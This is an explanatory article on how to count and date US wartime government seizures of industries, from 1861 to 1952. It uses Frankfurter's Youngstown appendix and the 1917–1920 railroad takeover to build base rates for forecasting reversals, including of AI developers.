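# Do wartime government seizures of strategic industries get reversed, and how fast?

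## What to define before counting seizures

A *seizure* is when a government takes possession of a private business or plant and runs it, or has somebody else run it, without the owner's consent. Governments at war have often seized railroads, mines, telephone systems and factories, usually because a strike, bad management or a refused order threatened something the army needed. The United States did this on a large scale in both world wars. It took the railroads at the end of December 1917 and gave them back on March 1, 1920. In May 1943 it took most of the country's coal mines and held them for a little over five months. In 1952 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Harry Truman had no authority to seize the steel mills.

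Forecasting a government takeover includes asking how likely the government is to give the company back, and when. People who study AI policy now ask these questions about the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Past seizures can provide a starting estimate, but it depends heavily on what the forecaster counts.

### Base rates, reference classes and open cases

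A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. A forecaster starts from the base rate and then adjusts for whatever is special about the case at hand.

In an invented example of ten seizures, the government returned eight businesses, after 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 27 months. It still holds the other two, one after 30 months and the other after 60. The base rate of return so far is 80 percent, but for a one-year forecast it is 60 percent, because six of the ten businesses came back within a year.

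Now suppose that the government made the six shortest seizures to stop strikes and the other four because it wanted the plants' output. All six strike seizures ended within a year and none of the output seizures did, so the 60 percent rate fits neither group. Splitting the class gives a better match to the new case but leaves less evidence, and four cases are very few to base a forecast on. The split is realistic: in an appendix to his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's steel ruling, Justice Felix Frankfurter listed presidential seizures, with the Second World War seizures that arose from labor disputes in one table and the rest in another.

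The two seizures still running are *open cases*. We know only the minimum length of each, and statisticians call such durations censored. *Survival probabilities (the Kaplan-Meier method)* (Bland, 1998) gives a medical example in which a patient who joined a study late may be alive after one year of follow-up, while a patient who joined at the start may have died after two. We know only that the late patient's survival time is at least one year.

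Leaving the two open cases out of the invented ten gives a return rate of 100 percent and an average of 10 months. Counting them as if they ended today raises the average to 17 months, which is still too low because both will last longer. The median is more reliable, since it falls between 8 and 12 months however long the two open cases last. In *The effect of ignoring censoring in survival analysis*, Bouaziz tested shortcuts like these with mathematical arguments and simulations, found that they perform poorly, and recommends methods built for censored data.

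### Forms of control, from lightest to heaviest

Seizure is one of many ways a government can direct a company. The forms below are ordered by how much of the owner's claim the government takes.

Production controls tell private firms what to make, for whom and with what materials, while the owners keep possession. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put defense orders first and steer industrial production. Because the government has no plant to return, these cases don't belong in a count of seizures. *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* (Blackman, 1967) also separates them, listing 71 seizures in one appendix and cases of production required by other means in another. Production controls can still lead to seizure, because Congress has several times made it the penalty for refusing a priority order. The Federal Enameling & Stamping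 Co. of McKees Rocks, Pennsylvania, failed to fill a compulsory order in 1918, and the War Department held its plant from September 23 to December 13.

In the lightest form of seizure, the government takes possession but leaves the old managers in charge. Truman's steel order let the companies' managers carry on, collect and pay out money in the companies' names, and even pay dividends. His Secretary of Commerce then named the company presidents as operating managers for the United States. Roosevelt had used similar wording in a wartime order that let managers keep their functions "to the maximum degree possible".

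A company belongs on the list of seizures if officials in fact took possession of it, but not if it merely fell within the wording of an order. *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) arose from the 1943 coal takeover, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the government had really taken the mine, because a taking entitles the owner to compensation. The government had required mine officials to act as its agents, flown the American flag at every mine and put up placards reading "United States Property!" All nine justices agreed that the government had taken the mine, although they split over who should bear the mine's losses. In *Marion & Rye Valley Ry. Co. v. United States* (1926), by contrast, the Court found that the company had lost nothing and that the government owed it nothing. President Woodrow Wilson's 1917 proclamation on the railroads was general enough to cover the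 company's line, but federal officials never took control of it and the company ran it as before.

A seizure goes further when the government also brings in new operators. In August 1942 the S. A. Woods Company, a Boston machinery and shell maker, defied a War Labor Board order on union terms. The two executives who controlled its stock would not cooperate with the Army, so the Army brought in the Murray Company of Texas as its agent, according to the Army's own historians, Fairchild and Grossman, in *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (1959). Murray ran the business until the end of August 1945, long after the Army could get its shells more cheaply elsewhere. The most severe seizures stop the owner's business altogether. In December 1917 the War Department requisitioned a carpet company's plant in Lowell, Massachusetts, for a cartridge maker to use, and kept it for two years.

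In a government shareholding, the government buys stock in a company, or demands it in return for money or contracts, and private investors hold the rest. A minority shareholder may have less say in daily operations than an Army officer in the plant, so a shareholding ranks above possession only in its claim on ownership. Possession usually responds to an event such as a strike or a war, and people start to question it once the event is over. Shareholdings tend to last because people don't question them until somebody proposes to sell the shares.

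*Nationalization* is lasting state ownership of a business. In his 1952 opinion on the steel case, Justice William O. Douglas wrote that a "permanent taking would amount to the nationalization of the industry," but that a temporary taking falls short of that. He added that the government owes compensation even when it holds a plant for only a week or a month. The Federalist Society, in a survey of later law, likewise finds that the length of an occupation does not decide whether the government is liable. Short seizures therefore belong in the count, including the government's seizure of a group of machine shops in Toledo, Ohio, which lasted from November 4 to November 6, 1944.

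Douglas's line is useful to lawyers, but it is a poor way for forecasters to choose cases, because nobody can be sure on the first day which side of it a taking will fall on. If the reference class includes only temporary takings, the return rate will be 100 percent by definition, which is no help in forecasting. The class has to include every taking, because whether a taking proves temporary is the outcome being forecast.

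Some writers use the word nationalization much more broadly than Douglas does. Democracy Collaborative's *A History of Nationalization in the United States*, which argues for a public takeover of fossil fuel companies, includes cases in which the government took control of a business without owning it. That definition covers the 1943 seizure of the coal mines, which the government reversed that October, but Douglas's does not. The claim that "the United States usually reverses its nationalizations" can therefore be true under the broader definition and close to a contradiction under his.

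### What "reversed" can mean

The word "reversed" causes more trouble than "seized". It has at least three meanings in ordinary use:

- possession ended, so that no official runs the business any longer;
- the original owners got the business back;
- the earlier rules returned, so that the government has no more power over the business than it had before.

In two American cases, the government gave up possession of a company without the owners regaining full control or all of their property. In the spring of 1942 it took the Brewster Aeronautical Corporation, an aircraft maker it considered badly managed, and left after 32 days. By Frankfurter's account, it had installed a new board and new officers, and the majority shareholders had committed their votes to the new president for two and a half years. The owners were the same people, but they had given up much of their power to choose who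 ran the company. The government seized York Safe & Lock in Pennsylvania in January 1944 and left in March 1945, but it had condemned a portion of the business and transferred it to another company, Blaw-Knox, so the owners got back only part of it.

Rules the government makes during a seizure survive more easily than its control does. Frankfurter noted that, unless his tables indicated otherwise, managers kept the changes the government had made in employment conditions, mostly wage increases and union rights. Counting only changes in possession would miss these lasting changes.

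A *reversal* is the end of government possession or control, with the business back in private hands, whether or not the original owners get it. In a *full reversal*, the original owners get the business back without lasting new controls, meaning powers that the government keeps over it. A *lasting change* is a wage increase, or a new agency, price, contract term or owner, that outlives the seizure. A wage increase alone does not prevent a full reversal, but a permanent requirement to ask a ministry before selling abroad does.

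### A common form for recording a case

Since people will disagree about what should count, it helps to write every case down in a way that lets them recount it. Four entries are enough. Here they are for Air Associates, a New Jersey aircraft-parts company that the War Department seized during a labor dispute, using the account by Fairchild and Grossman:

- Taken: October 31, 1941.
- Returned: December 29, 1941.
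- To whom: the company, with the same shareholders, under a new president.
- What stayed: a union contract signed three days before the return; the new president, until the old management regained control in April 1942.

The *time to return* runs from the day the government took possession to the day it gave possession up, which was 59 days for Air Associates. The day of possession can differ from the date of the order. President Roosevelt signed the Air Associates order on October 30, and an Army colonel arrived the next morning. At Smith & Wesson, the gun maker, the gap in 1918 was almost two weeks. Counting from the order would hardly change the length of a two-year seizure, but it could double the length of a short one.

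If the government still holds the property, the entry under "Returned" is "still held" with the date of the last check. If the seizure ended but the date is unknown, the entry is a question mark, as in Frankfurter's tables for some of the Civil War telegraph lines. Those lines were returned, so counting them as still held would be wrong.

Whether a seizure counts as reversed, and how quickly, depends on how reversal is defined. Suppose a government seizes Northfield Radio, an invented company that is the only maker of a military receiver, and returns it to the same shareholders fourteen months later. While in possession, the government requires Northfield to get a licence for every foreign sale, and that rule stays in force until the legislature repeals it seven years after the seizure. A forecaster who predicted a reversal within two years would be right if reversal means that the government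 gives up possession, or that the owners get their company back. The forecaster would be wrong by five years if it means that Northfield is as free as it was before. If the government had instead sold the firm to a competitor after fourteen months, it would have given up possession on the same date, but the owners would not have got their company back.

### How counts go wrong

The safe way to date a return is to find the day officials left and use the law only as a clue. People often use the date the law expired instead. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 gave the president power to seize strike-bound plants. According to Frankfurter, the power to seize new plants ended on December 31, 1946, and the power to keep running plants already seized ended on June 30, 1947. The government had returned most plants seized under the act long before either date. The 1916 law that Wilson used to seize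 the railroads had no time limit. It was still in force after their return in 1920, and Truman relied on it for further railroad seizures in 1948 and 1950. Expiry does sometimes force the government out, as it seems to have done with the soft-coal mines, which the government seized in May 1946 and gave up on June 30, 1947, the day its power to run them lapsed.

The share of seizures reversed can depend heavily on whether one counts decisions or firms. Suppose a government seizes 20 single plants and returns 15, and also seizes an industry with 500 mines and returns them all on one day. Counted by decision, it reversed 16 of 21 seizures, or 76 percent. Counted by firm, it reversed 515 of 520, or 99 percent. The 500 mines add almost nothing to the evidence, because a single decision returned them all. Published totals mix these units. The Independent Institute, for example, counts 28 seizures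 by Truman in labor disputes between April 1945 and August 1946, some of single businesses and some of "entire industries". Adding such a total to Blackman's 71 would also count many of the same events twice.

The count also needs a rule for repeated seizures. The government returned the coal mines on October 12, 1943, and took them again on November 1, which could count as two seizures or as one lasting until June 1944. It seized the same mines again in 1945 and 1946. *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* dealt with the spring 1943 seizure, and a separate suit, *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, concerned the orders of November 1943, 1945 and 1946. The simplest rule is to count each new order after a return as a new case, provided the record also shows how long the return lasted, in this case only twenty days. Otherwise, a forecaster estimating whether an owner will be free of government control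 a year from now would count the October return as a success.

Seizures that never ended are the easiest to miss, because historians usually find seizures through the documents that closed them, such as return orders, settlements or compensation lawsuits. Lists of presidential seizure orders also miss industries that the government built in wartime and kept, of which atomic energy is the main American example. Whether to count these industries is debatable, since no private owner was waiting to get them back, but leaving them out raises the measured reversal rate, so it should be a deliberate choice.

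## Counting the American plant seizures of 1861 to 1952

The best single list of American seizures is the second appendix to Justice Frankfurter's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court steel ruling. It has 85 entries: three from the Civil War, eleven from the First World War and 71 from 1941 to 1952. For 82 of them, Frankfurter gives the dates when the government took and gave up the property.

Frankfurter compiled the list to test the Truman administration's claim that earlier presidents had established a power to seize plants without a statute. In the main text of his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), he counts eleven seizures by Wilson and twelve by Roosevelt before June 1943, when Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act. The appendix includes the same seizures. He left the steel seizure off the list because it was still in effect.

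For the First World War he used documents in the National Archives and Senate committee hearings on the munitions industry. For 1941 onward he relied mainly on the published decisions of the War Labor Board, the agency that settled wartime labor disputes, along with *New York Times* stories, a 1946 government report and an unpublished 1948 doctoral dissertation. He left out one railroad, the Philadelphia, Wilmington & Baltimore, which federal authorities seized in March 1861, because he could not find the original documents. A later writer on railroad control reported that its owners got it back "shortly thereafter". The omission removes a short case from the Civil War period, where the only dated entry is the railroad seizure of 1862 to 1865, which lasted 1,171 days.

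All 82 dated seizures ended, but the list omits the industries that the government built and kept, so it is mainly useful for measuring how long seizures lasted.

### What one entry covers

Frankfurter's list gives a national industry one entry, just as it does a factory. The country's railroads are one entry in 1943, and so is the Atlantic Basin Iron Works in Brooklyn. An entry from October 1945 covers half of the nation's oil refining capacity. Frankfurter also combines into one entry the seven orders Roosevelt used to seize anthracite (hard coal) mines in August and September 1944. Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company, has three entries because the government took different parts of it at different times.

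Twelve of the 71 entries since 1941 cover all or much of a national industry: coal six times, railroads four times, and oil refining and meatpacking once each. Their median time to return is about 149 days, compared with 96 days for the other 59, which cover single companies or local groups of employers. Governments may find it harder to return a whole industry, but the evidence is weak because return times for the twelve range from 9 to 635 days.

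Blackman's book on labor disputes also lists 71 seizures, but the match is a coincidence. Frankfurter's 71 begin in 1941 and include eight seizures that had nothing to do with labor. A list closer to Blackman's subject would have 67 seizures: Frankfurter's other 63, three from the First World War for which he gives labor difficulties as a reason, and the steel seizure. The remaining difference of four probably comes from how the two men split or merged orders. For example, Frankfurter's table has one entry for the San Francisco machine shops, although Roosevelt seized them with two orders.

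Two of Frankfurter's entries were publicly owned. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power belonged to the city, and the Grand River Dam Authority was a power project of the state of Oklahoma. A strict definition of seizure would exclude both. The federal government held the first for 6 days, one of the shortest seizures, and the second for 1,715 days, the longest, so removing them leaves the median unchanged.

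### Correcting the dates

The transcription on the legal website Justia contains five impossible dates. The rest of each entry shows what the date should be.

| Entry | Date in the transcription | Corrected date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosler Safe Co. | Taken 9/23/19, returned 2/25/19 | Taken 9/23/18 | The War Department's order bears the date 9/23/18 |
| North American Aviation | Returned 7/2/71 | Returned 7/2/41 | The opinion dates from 1952, and the strike ended in June 1941 |
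| Railroads | Taken 12/30/45, returned 1/18/44 | Taken 12/30/43 | The order is in the 1943 volume of the *Federal Register* |
| Lord Manufacturing Co. | Taken 10/24/45, returned 8/25/45 | Taken 10/24/44 | The order is in the 1944 volume |
| Grand River Dam Authority | Returned 7/41/46 | Returned 7/31/46 | Congress ordered the return in an act of July 31, 1946 |

These corrections are inferences. The official text, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports Volume 343* (1952), pages 620 to 628, is the place to check any date that a forecast depends on. Wrong dates that are still possible would be harder to notice than impossible ones. Jenkins Bros., a Connecticut company, has the same *Federal Register* page number as the Los Angeles water department, whose order came seven weeks earlier, so the transcriber sometimes copied from the wrong line. Jenkins also has the same dates as the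 next entry, a Kentucky maker of radio tubes, but the two orders have consecutive numbers, so those dates may well be right.

Five entries have two return dates because the government gave the plants back in stages. The times below run to the later date, since the government still held some of the plants until then. For the oil refineries, Frankfurter gives only "February 1946" as the end date, so the calculation uses the middle of the month.

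### How long the government held on

The table uses Frankfurter's periods, counted from his date of taking. That is the date of the order for some entries and the day officials arrived for others.

| Period and kind of seizure | Entries | With both dates | Median days to return | Returned within 90 days | Returned within a year | Longest (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil War | 3 | 1 | 1,171 | 0 | 0 | 1,171 |
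| First World War | 11 | 10 | 396 | 1 | 3 | 794 |
| Labor disputes, June to December 1941 | 3 | 3 | 60 | 2 | 3 | 136 |
| Labor disputes, December 1941 to June 1943 | 5 | 5 | 415 | 1 | 2 | 1,290 |
| Labor disputes, June 1943 to August 1945 | 43 | 43 | 85 | 22 | 40 | 447 |
| Labor disputes, August 1945 to December 1946 | 9 | 9 | 118 | 4 | 7 | 405 |
| Labor disputes, 1948 to 1952 | 3 | 3 | 635 | 1 | 1 | 685 |
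| Other reasons, 1941 to 1946 | 8 | 8 | 365 | 1 | 4 | 1,715 |
| All, 1941 to 1952 | 71 | 71 | 104 | 31 | 57 | 1,715 |

For the 71 seizures since 1941, the median time to return was 104 days. The government returned 44 percent of them within 90 days and 80 percent within a year. Measuring to the first return instead of the last lowers the median to 95 days and raises the 90-day share to 48 percent. The average is 224 days, more than twice the median, because a few seizures lasted for years.

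Of the 40 seizures that lasted more than 90 days, 26 ended within a year. Ten of the other 14 ended in their second year. The four that lasted more than two years all began between November 1941 and June 1943. They were the Grand River Dam Authority, the Toledo, Peoria and Western railroad, S. A. Woods, and Howarth Pivoted Bearings, a Philadelphia company that the Navy took over because of inefficient management.

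The 63 labor seizures were also typically shorter, with a median of 95 days compared with about a year for the other eight. A strike can end within hours, but late deliveries and bad management take longer to fix. The eight include the Oklahoma dam, a bombsight parts plant whose work the Navy found unacceptable, an explosives maker whose officials had apparently bribed procurement officers, and Lord Manufacturing, which refused the Navy's prices. Of the eight, only the Brewster Aeronautical seizure was short, at 32 days.

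The ten dated seizures of the First World War lasted much longer, with a median of 13 months. Only three ended within a year, and all three began in September 1918, less than two months before the armistice. Four of the ten were of buildings that the War Department wanted for cartridge makers, so there was no dispute to settle.

### Settlement or peace

In all ten of those First World War cases, which include the railroads and telegraph lines as well as single plants, the government kept the property until the fighting ended. The earliest return came 32 days after the armistice of November 11, 1918, and the median return came about six months after it.

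It also holds for Smith & Wesson, a Massachusetts gun maker seized over a labor dispute. The War Department took possession on September 13, 1918, had a government corporation run the plant, ended the company's discrimination against union members and left on January 31, 1919. In 1944 Attorney General Francis Biddle told a House committee that no First World War statute could justify the seizure, so Wilson must have used an inherent presidential power. Frankfurter rejected this in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court ruling. He wrote that, whatever the statutes allowed, the officers who took the plant thought they were acting under them.

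Many seizures in the Second World War ended sooner because the dispute ended. Frankfurter records fourteen labor seizures since 1941 in which the government returned the property when the parties came to terms or one side gave up its demands. Their median time to return was 53 days. The strike usually ended much earlier. In about thirty of the 63 labor cases it stopped on the day of the seizure, and the government stayed until it had some assurance that the strike would not resume. At Western Electric's plant in Baltimore, where workers had struck against a ruling that forbade segregation, the strike ended on December 19, 1943, and the government left on March 23, 1944. The 1943 act required the president to return a plant within 60 days of restoring its productive efficiency, but it let him judge when efficiency had been restored.

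Most of the others ended when peace came. When Japan surrendered on August 14, 1945, the government held property under 26 of Frankfurter's entries. Within ten weeks it had given up all the property under 21 of them, 13 of those in the week from August 25 to August 31. Some of these seizures had lasted three years and others less than a month.

Seizures made near the end of the war make returns across the whole list look faster than they should. The government took the Springfield Plywood Company in Oregon on July 25, 1945, and returned it 36 days later. That quick return reflects how close the war was to its end, and is weak evidence of how quickly the government would have returned the plant in 1943.

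One way to correct for this is to treat every labor seizure still running on August 14, 1945, as having an unknown end date. The government had begun 51 labor seizures by then and ended 29. For the other 22, this gives only a minimum duration, from 14 days for a rubber company in Detroit to 1,242 days for the Toledo, Peoria and Western.

The Kaplan-Meier method handles such data by going through the durations in order and recalculating the share still held each time a seizure ends. Each recalculation counts only the seizures that had been under observation for that long. At day 95, for instance, one of the 21 such seizures ended, so the estimated share still held falls by one twenty-first, from 58.2 percent to 55.4 percent.

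| 51 labor seizures begun before Japan's surrender | As it happened | Surrender treated as a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Median days to return | 91 | 136 |
| Returned within 90 days | 49% | 42% |
| Returned within a year | 88% | 64% |

The second column is a better guide for a forecaster who does not expect the emergency to end soon. It may still be too optimistic. The method assumes the 22 open cases would have ended as quickly as the others, but many were open because the employer had refused the government's terms.

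Frankfurter's notes on working conditions support this. For ten labor seizures, he records a wage increase or a union rule that applied only during the seizure. Eight of the ten ended in the ten weeks after the surrender. These cases had no settlement. The government imposed the War Labor Board's terms, kept the plant until the war was over and then left, and the employer was free to drop the terms. By the definition of a full reversal, these are the most complete reversals in the list, and they took longer than the settlements, with a median of 120 days.

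### Nominal and contested seizures

Most wartime seizures changed very little inside the plant. Willcox and Landis (1948), in *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes*, describe them as usually "little more than a formal gesture" that persuaded workers and employers to carry on in the name of the United States. As in the steel seizure, the old managers usually kept their posts. The owner's contracts stayed in force, the company paid its taxes as before, and the workers did not become civil servants. The government therefore had little to undo when it returned the business, which must help explain the short times in the table.

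Their article argues that seizure is the best way to handle strikes in essential industries, so they had a reason to make it sound harmless. But they also criticize the wartime practice and propose that an outside manager replace the top executive. They write that control was more than nominal where the company itself had defied the government, citing Montgomery Ward, S. A. Woods and the Toledo, Peoria and Western. Frankfurter's list has five entries for these three companies, with a median duration of 407 days.

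A seizure could end easily when the owner did not object, as at North American Aviation. On June 9, 1941, Roosevelt sent the Army to take the company's aircraft plant in Inglewood, California, where strikers were blocking the gates. Justice Robert Jackson, Roosevelt's Attorney General at the time, later wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court steel case that the owners' acquiescence had amounted "to all but consent". National union leaders also approved, because the strike broke the union's own agreement. The strike ended the day after the seizure. The company and the union agreed on a wage increase and on maintenance of membership, which required union members to stay in the union for the length of the contract. The government left on July 2, after 23 days. A strict forecaster might leave this case out, because the definition of a seizure requires that the owner did not consent.

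Coal mines were much harder to give back. The government seized them six times between May 1943 and May 1946, sometimes taking the whole industry and sometimes only the anthracite or the bituminous (soft coal) mines. Each seizure ended, after between 51 and 405 days. But a new strike began on the day the first seizure ended, and the government seized mines again twenty days later. Although the median seizure lasted only about six months, the government held at least some mines on 1,184 of the 1,520 days from the first seizure to the last return, or 78 percent.

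Seizure did not always get the miners back to work, either. In the spring of 1945 the anthracite miners stayed out through the whole seizure, and according to Frankfurter the strike ended the day after the government left. Willcox and Landis quote the labor specialist Edwin Witte calling this the only wartime case in which strikers did not go back under government control. The last coal seizure, in 1946, had the most lasting effects. The Secretary of the Interior signed a contract with the miners' union that provided a wage increase, a welfare and retirement fund and safety rules, and by Frankfurter's account the owners kept all three. Only the union's right to represent supervisors ended with the seizure.

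The government returned the railroads faster at first. After the long federal takeover of the First World War, it seized them all again in December 1943 and returned them after 19 days, when the parties accepted Roosevelt's compromise on wages. In May 1946 it held them for nine days, and the unions gave in after a two-day strike. The seizure of May 1948 lasted 60 days. The companies kept running the trains and collecting the profits, while a federal judge ruled that the United States had become the employer and barred the workers from striking. Railroad union leaders demanded that the government take the revenues as well as the employees. Willcox and Landis agreed that the arrangement was one-sided, since the workers had lost their main means of pressure and the companies had lost almost nothing.

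That may be partly why the next seizure dragged on. Truman took the railroads on August 27, 1950, two months into the Korean War, and kept them until May 23, 1952, ten days before the Court ruled against him on steel. Workers walked out three times in those 21 months. With the war still going on, the seizure could end only when the parties agreed on wages. Someone who had studied only the seizures of 1943, 1946 and 1948 would have expected it to last a few weeks. A smaller seizure, of the Rock Island railroad, began seven weeks before this one and ended on the same day.

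The quickest return at Montgomery Ward did not settle the dispute. The company had ignored a War Labor Board order to recognize a union, and Frankfurter dates the government's seizure in Chicago to April 25, 1944. The next day, according to the *ABA Journal*'s *April 8, 1952*, thirty soldiers with rifles marched into the company's headquarters there and carried its head, Sewell Avery, out of his office. The government left on May 9, after 14 days, having extended the old union contract until the workers could vote on who should represent them. Twelve days later it seized a Montgomery Ward factory in Springfield, Illinois, and kept it for more than a year. In late December it took the company's premises in Detroit and elsewhere and held them until October 18, 1945. The union rules it had imposed there lapsed when it left. The *ABA Journal* describes the Chicago workers as on strike, but Frankfurter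 lists no stoppage.

The Toledo, Peoria and Western, a small railroad, had the longest labor seizure. The government took it on March 21, 1942, after a strike of nearly three months, and kept it for 1,290 days because the owners and the unions never settled their dispute. The wage increase the government introduced ended when its control did. After the return in October 1945, the railroad shut down in what Willcox and Landis call a "virtual lockout". The government did not step in again, so people who depended on the line went to court. A federal judge decided in 1946 that he could appoint a receiver, an official who runs a business on a court's behalf, to operate it for the public. An appeals court overturned that decision but allowed an order requiring the company to keep the trains running. The owners had regained possession of the railroad, but within months they were under a court's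 orders.

The Navy seized York Safe & Lock, which lost part of its business to Blaw-Knox, because of inefficient management and late deliveries, not a labor dispute. It ran the company with its own appointees. Frankfurter writes in his table that they operated the company for the duration of the war, but he dates its return to March 15, 1945, almost two months before the war with Germany ended.

In the record below, "nothing" means that Frankfurter lists no change that outlasted the seizure, and dates are his, with the corrections above.

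| Business | Taken | Returned | Days | To whom | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith & Wesson | Sept. 13, 1918 | Jan. 31, 1919 | 140 | The company | Not recorded |
| North American Aviation | June 9, 1941 | July 2, 1941 | 23 | The company | Wage increase; maintenance of membership |
| Toledo, Peoria and Western | March 21, 1942 | Oct. 1, 1945 | 1,290 | The company | Nothing |
| Coal mines | May 2, 1943 | Oct. 12, 1943 | 163 | The owners | Longer hours to raise pay |
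| Coal mines | Nov. 1, 1943 | June 21, 1944 | 233 | The owners | New wages and hours |
| Railroads | Dec. 30, 1943 | Jan. 18, 1944 | 19 | The companies | Wage compromise |
| York Safe & Lock | Jan. 23, 1944 | March 15, 1945 | 417 | The company, except the part given to Blaw-Knox | The loss of that part |
| Montgomery Ward, Chicago | April 25, 1944 | May 9, 1944 | 14 | The company | Nothing |
| Montgomery Ward, Springfield factory | May 21, 1944 | July 2, 1945 | 407 | The company | Maintenance of membership; union dues taken from pay |
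| Anthracite mines | Aug. 23, 1944 | Feb. 24, 1945 | 185 | The owners | Nothing |
| Montgomery Ward, Detroit and elsewhere | Dec. 27, 1944 | Oct. 18, 1945 | 295 | The company | Nothing |
| Bituminous mines | April 10, 1945 | May 12 to Oct. 25, 1945 | 198 | The owners | Wage increase |
| Anthracite mines | May 3, 1945 | June 23, 1945 | 51 | The owners | Wage increase |
| Railroads | May 17, 1946 | May 26, 1946 | 9 | The companies | Wage compromise |
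| Bituminous mines | May 21, 1946 | June 30, 1947 | 405 | The owners | Wage increase; welfare and retirement fund; safety rules |
| Railroads | May 10, 1948 | July 9, 1948 | 60 | The companies | Wage increase |
| Railroads | Aug. 27, 1950 | May 23, 1952 | 635 | The companies | Wage increase |

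## The railroad takeover of 1917 to 1920

The railroads were the largest American seizure of the First World War and, at 794 days, the longest of those for which Frankfurter gave dates. On December 28, 1917, almost nine months after the country entered the war, the federal government took possession of nearly every railroad in the United States. A new agency, the United States Railroad Administration, ran them until March 1, 1920. The armistice came less than eleven months after the takeover, but the government held the lines for almost sixteen more months while Congress, the owners and the unions argued over what to do with them.

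### Why voluntary coordination failed

In April 1917 the heads of the railroads pledged to run their competing lines as one national effort and put a committee of five executives, the Railroads' War Board, in charge. Dixon (1922), in *Railroads and Government*, credits the board with a good deal: by December the railroads had carried almost 1.9 million troops, and the board had pooled box cars, cut passenger trains and persuaded shippers to load cars to 10 percent above their marked capacity.

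But the board had no legal power over its members, and each railroad went on serving its own customers. A railroad that sent freight over a rival's emptier line lost the revenue, and federal law forbade the railroads to share it afterwards. The Justice Department inquired during 1917 into how far they were cooperating. The board did not order the eastern railroads to operate as a unit, regardless of ownership, until November 24, and by then officials in Washington had lost patience. Wilson (1917), in *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*, praised the executives but pointed out that they could not compensate the railroads that lost money by following their orders. He added that every other great power in the war had already taken control of its railways.

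The government had caused part of the trouble. Officials handed out priority tags so freely that at times more than 80 percent of the freight had priority. The Army and Navy had taken many coastal ships, which pushed more cargo onto the trains. A very hard winter also blocked the ports. The congestion was almost entirely in the East, with none west of Chicago. Dixon thinks the railroads might have coped with it if Congress had suspended the antitrust law.

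The railroads' financial problems were harder to solve. They needed to borrow for new equipment while the Treasury was selling war bonds to the same investors. They also needed higher rates, which regulators were slow to grant, and their workers wanted raises. The government can end a seizure over a strike when the two sides settle, but no single agreement could have removed all of these reasons for federal control.

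### What the government took and what it paid

By proclamation, Wilson (1917) took possession of every railroad system in the continental United States at noon on December 28. The seizure included the systems' ships, terminals, sleeping cars, grain elevators, warehouses and telegraph lines, but not street railways or electric railways between towns. Wilson named his Treasury Secretary, William G. McAdoo, Director General of Railroads. The companies' directors and officers were to carry on as usual until McAdoo ordered otherwise.

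McAdoo put an experienced railroad executive in charge of each region and usually chose the managers of the larger lines from their own staffs. These men had to leave their companies and become government employees, but many were running private railroads again by 1922, so the return to private control did not depend on finding experienced managers.

The government rented the railroads rather than buying them. The Federal Control Act of March 21, 1918, let the president guarantee each company a yearly payment of up to its average operating income for the three years ending in June 1917 (U.S. Congress, 1918). The government kept any surplus and covered any shortfall. It had to return each property in about as good repair as it had found it. A company that refused the terms could take 90 percent of the estimated payment and argue for more before referees, and then in the Court of Claims.

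The rent was about $945 million a year. Of the largest railroads, 161 signed contracts, while 57 large railroads and terminal companies did not. The Southern Railway refused because it had recently paid for improvements that had not yet raised its earnings in the three years used to set the rent. Dixon considers the terms fair overall because those years included one poor year and the best year in the railroads' history. The final version of the standard contract appeared only in late October 1918, about two weeks before the armistice.

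Some owners didn't want their railroads back. On June 29, 1918, the government released 2,161 short lines, including factory sidings, electric lines and switching companies. Many of the independent lines relied on larger railroads for their traffic and feared the government would route it elsewhere. The government offered them a contract protecting their share of traffic, but by the end of 1919 only 134 of about 800 had signed it. Most of the rest doubted they could enforce it.

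### Wages, rates and the operating loss

The Railroad Administration raised wages from January 1, 1918, but did not raise rates much before July. Dixon attributes the whole 1918 deficit, about $200 million, to that lag. The agency also extended the eight-hour day, with time and a half for overtime, and signed national agreements with the unions. In 1919 costs kept rising while rates did not, and steel and coal strikes cut traffic in the fall.

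In early 1919 the Railroad Administration asked Congress for another $750 million, but a Senate filibuster blocked the request, and the money did not arrive until July. In the meantime the agency delayed paying bills and gave railroads and equipment makers certificates of debt instead of cash.

Walker D. Hines, who succeeded McAdoo as Director General, put the total loss at about $900 million in April 1920. A year later James C. Davis, then Director General, raised the estimate to more than $1.2 billion. Dixon's total, which includes the income guarantee that followed the railroads' return, is at least $1.85 billion.

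These losses are weak evidence that private managers would have done better, though opponents of government operation could point to them. Dixon thinks that private companies facing the same wages and prices in 1919 would probably have had about the same results, and that many would have come close to bankruptcy. The operating figures are mixed. The average load of a freight car rose from 27.0 tons in 1917 to 29.1 in 1918, then fell to 27.8 in 1919. The average daily distance per car fell from 26.1 miles to 24.9 and then 23.1.

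The losses also made it harder to hand the lines back, because many railroads could not have covered their costs on the day of the return. A quick return therefore required Congress to pass a law that included funding.

### The promise of return

The administration's first bill did not promise to return the railroads. According to an International News Service report of January 4, 1918, it provided for federal control to last through the war and "until congress shall thereafter order otherwise." Wilson and McAdoo had directed the drafting, and Thetus Sims, the Tennessee Democrat who chaired the House committee in charge, had introduced the bill. Claude Kitchin, the Democratic leader in the House, saw that under this wording Congress could continue government operation by doing nothing. He said a single filibustering senator could keep the railroads in government hands for years. Representative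 John Baer of North Dakota expected the clause to lead to government ownership unless federal operation failed completely.

This is the strongest evidence that return was not certain. The wording came from the people who already had possession of the railroads, and it made government control the default. Sims defended it by arguing that Congress could not know what conditions would be like after the war. He said that if government operation succeeded, nothing could resist the demand for public ownership. Kitchin's worry was also realistic, because a filibuster blocked money for the railroads the next year.

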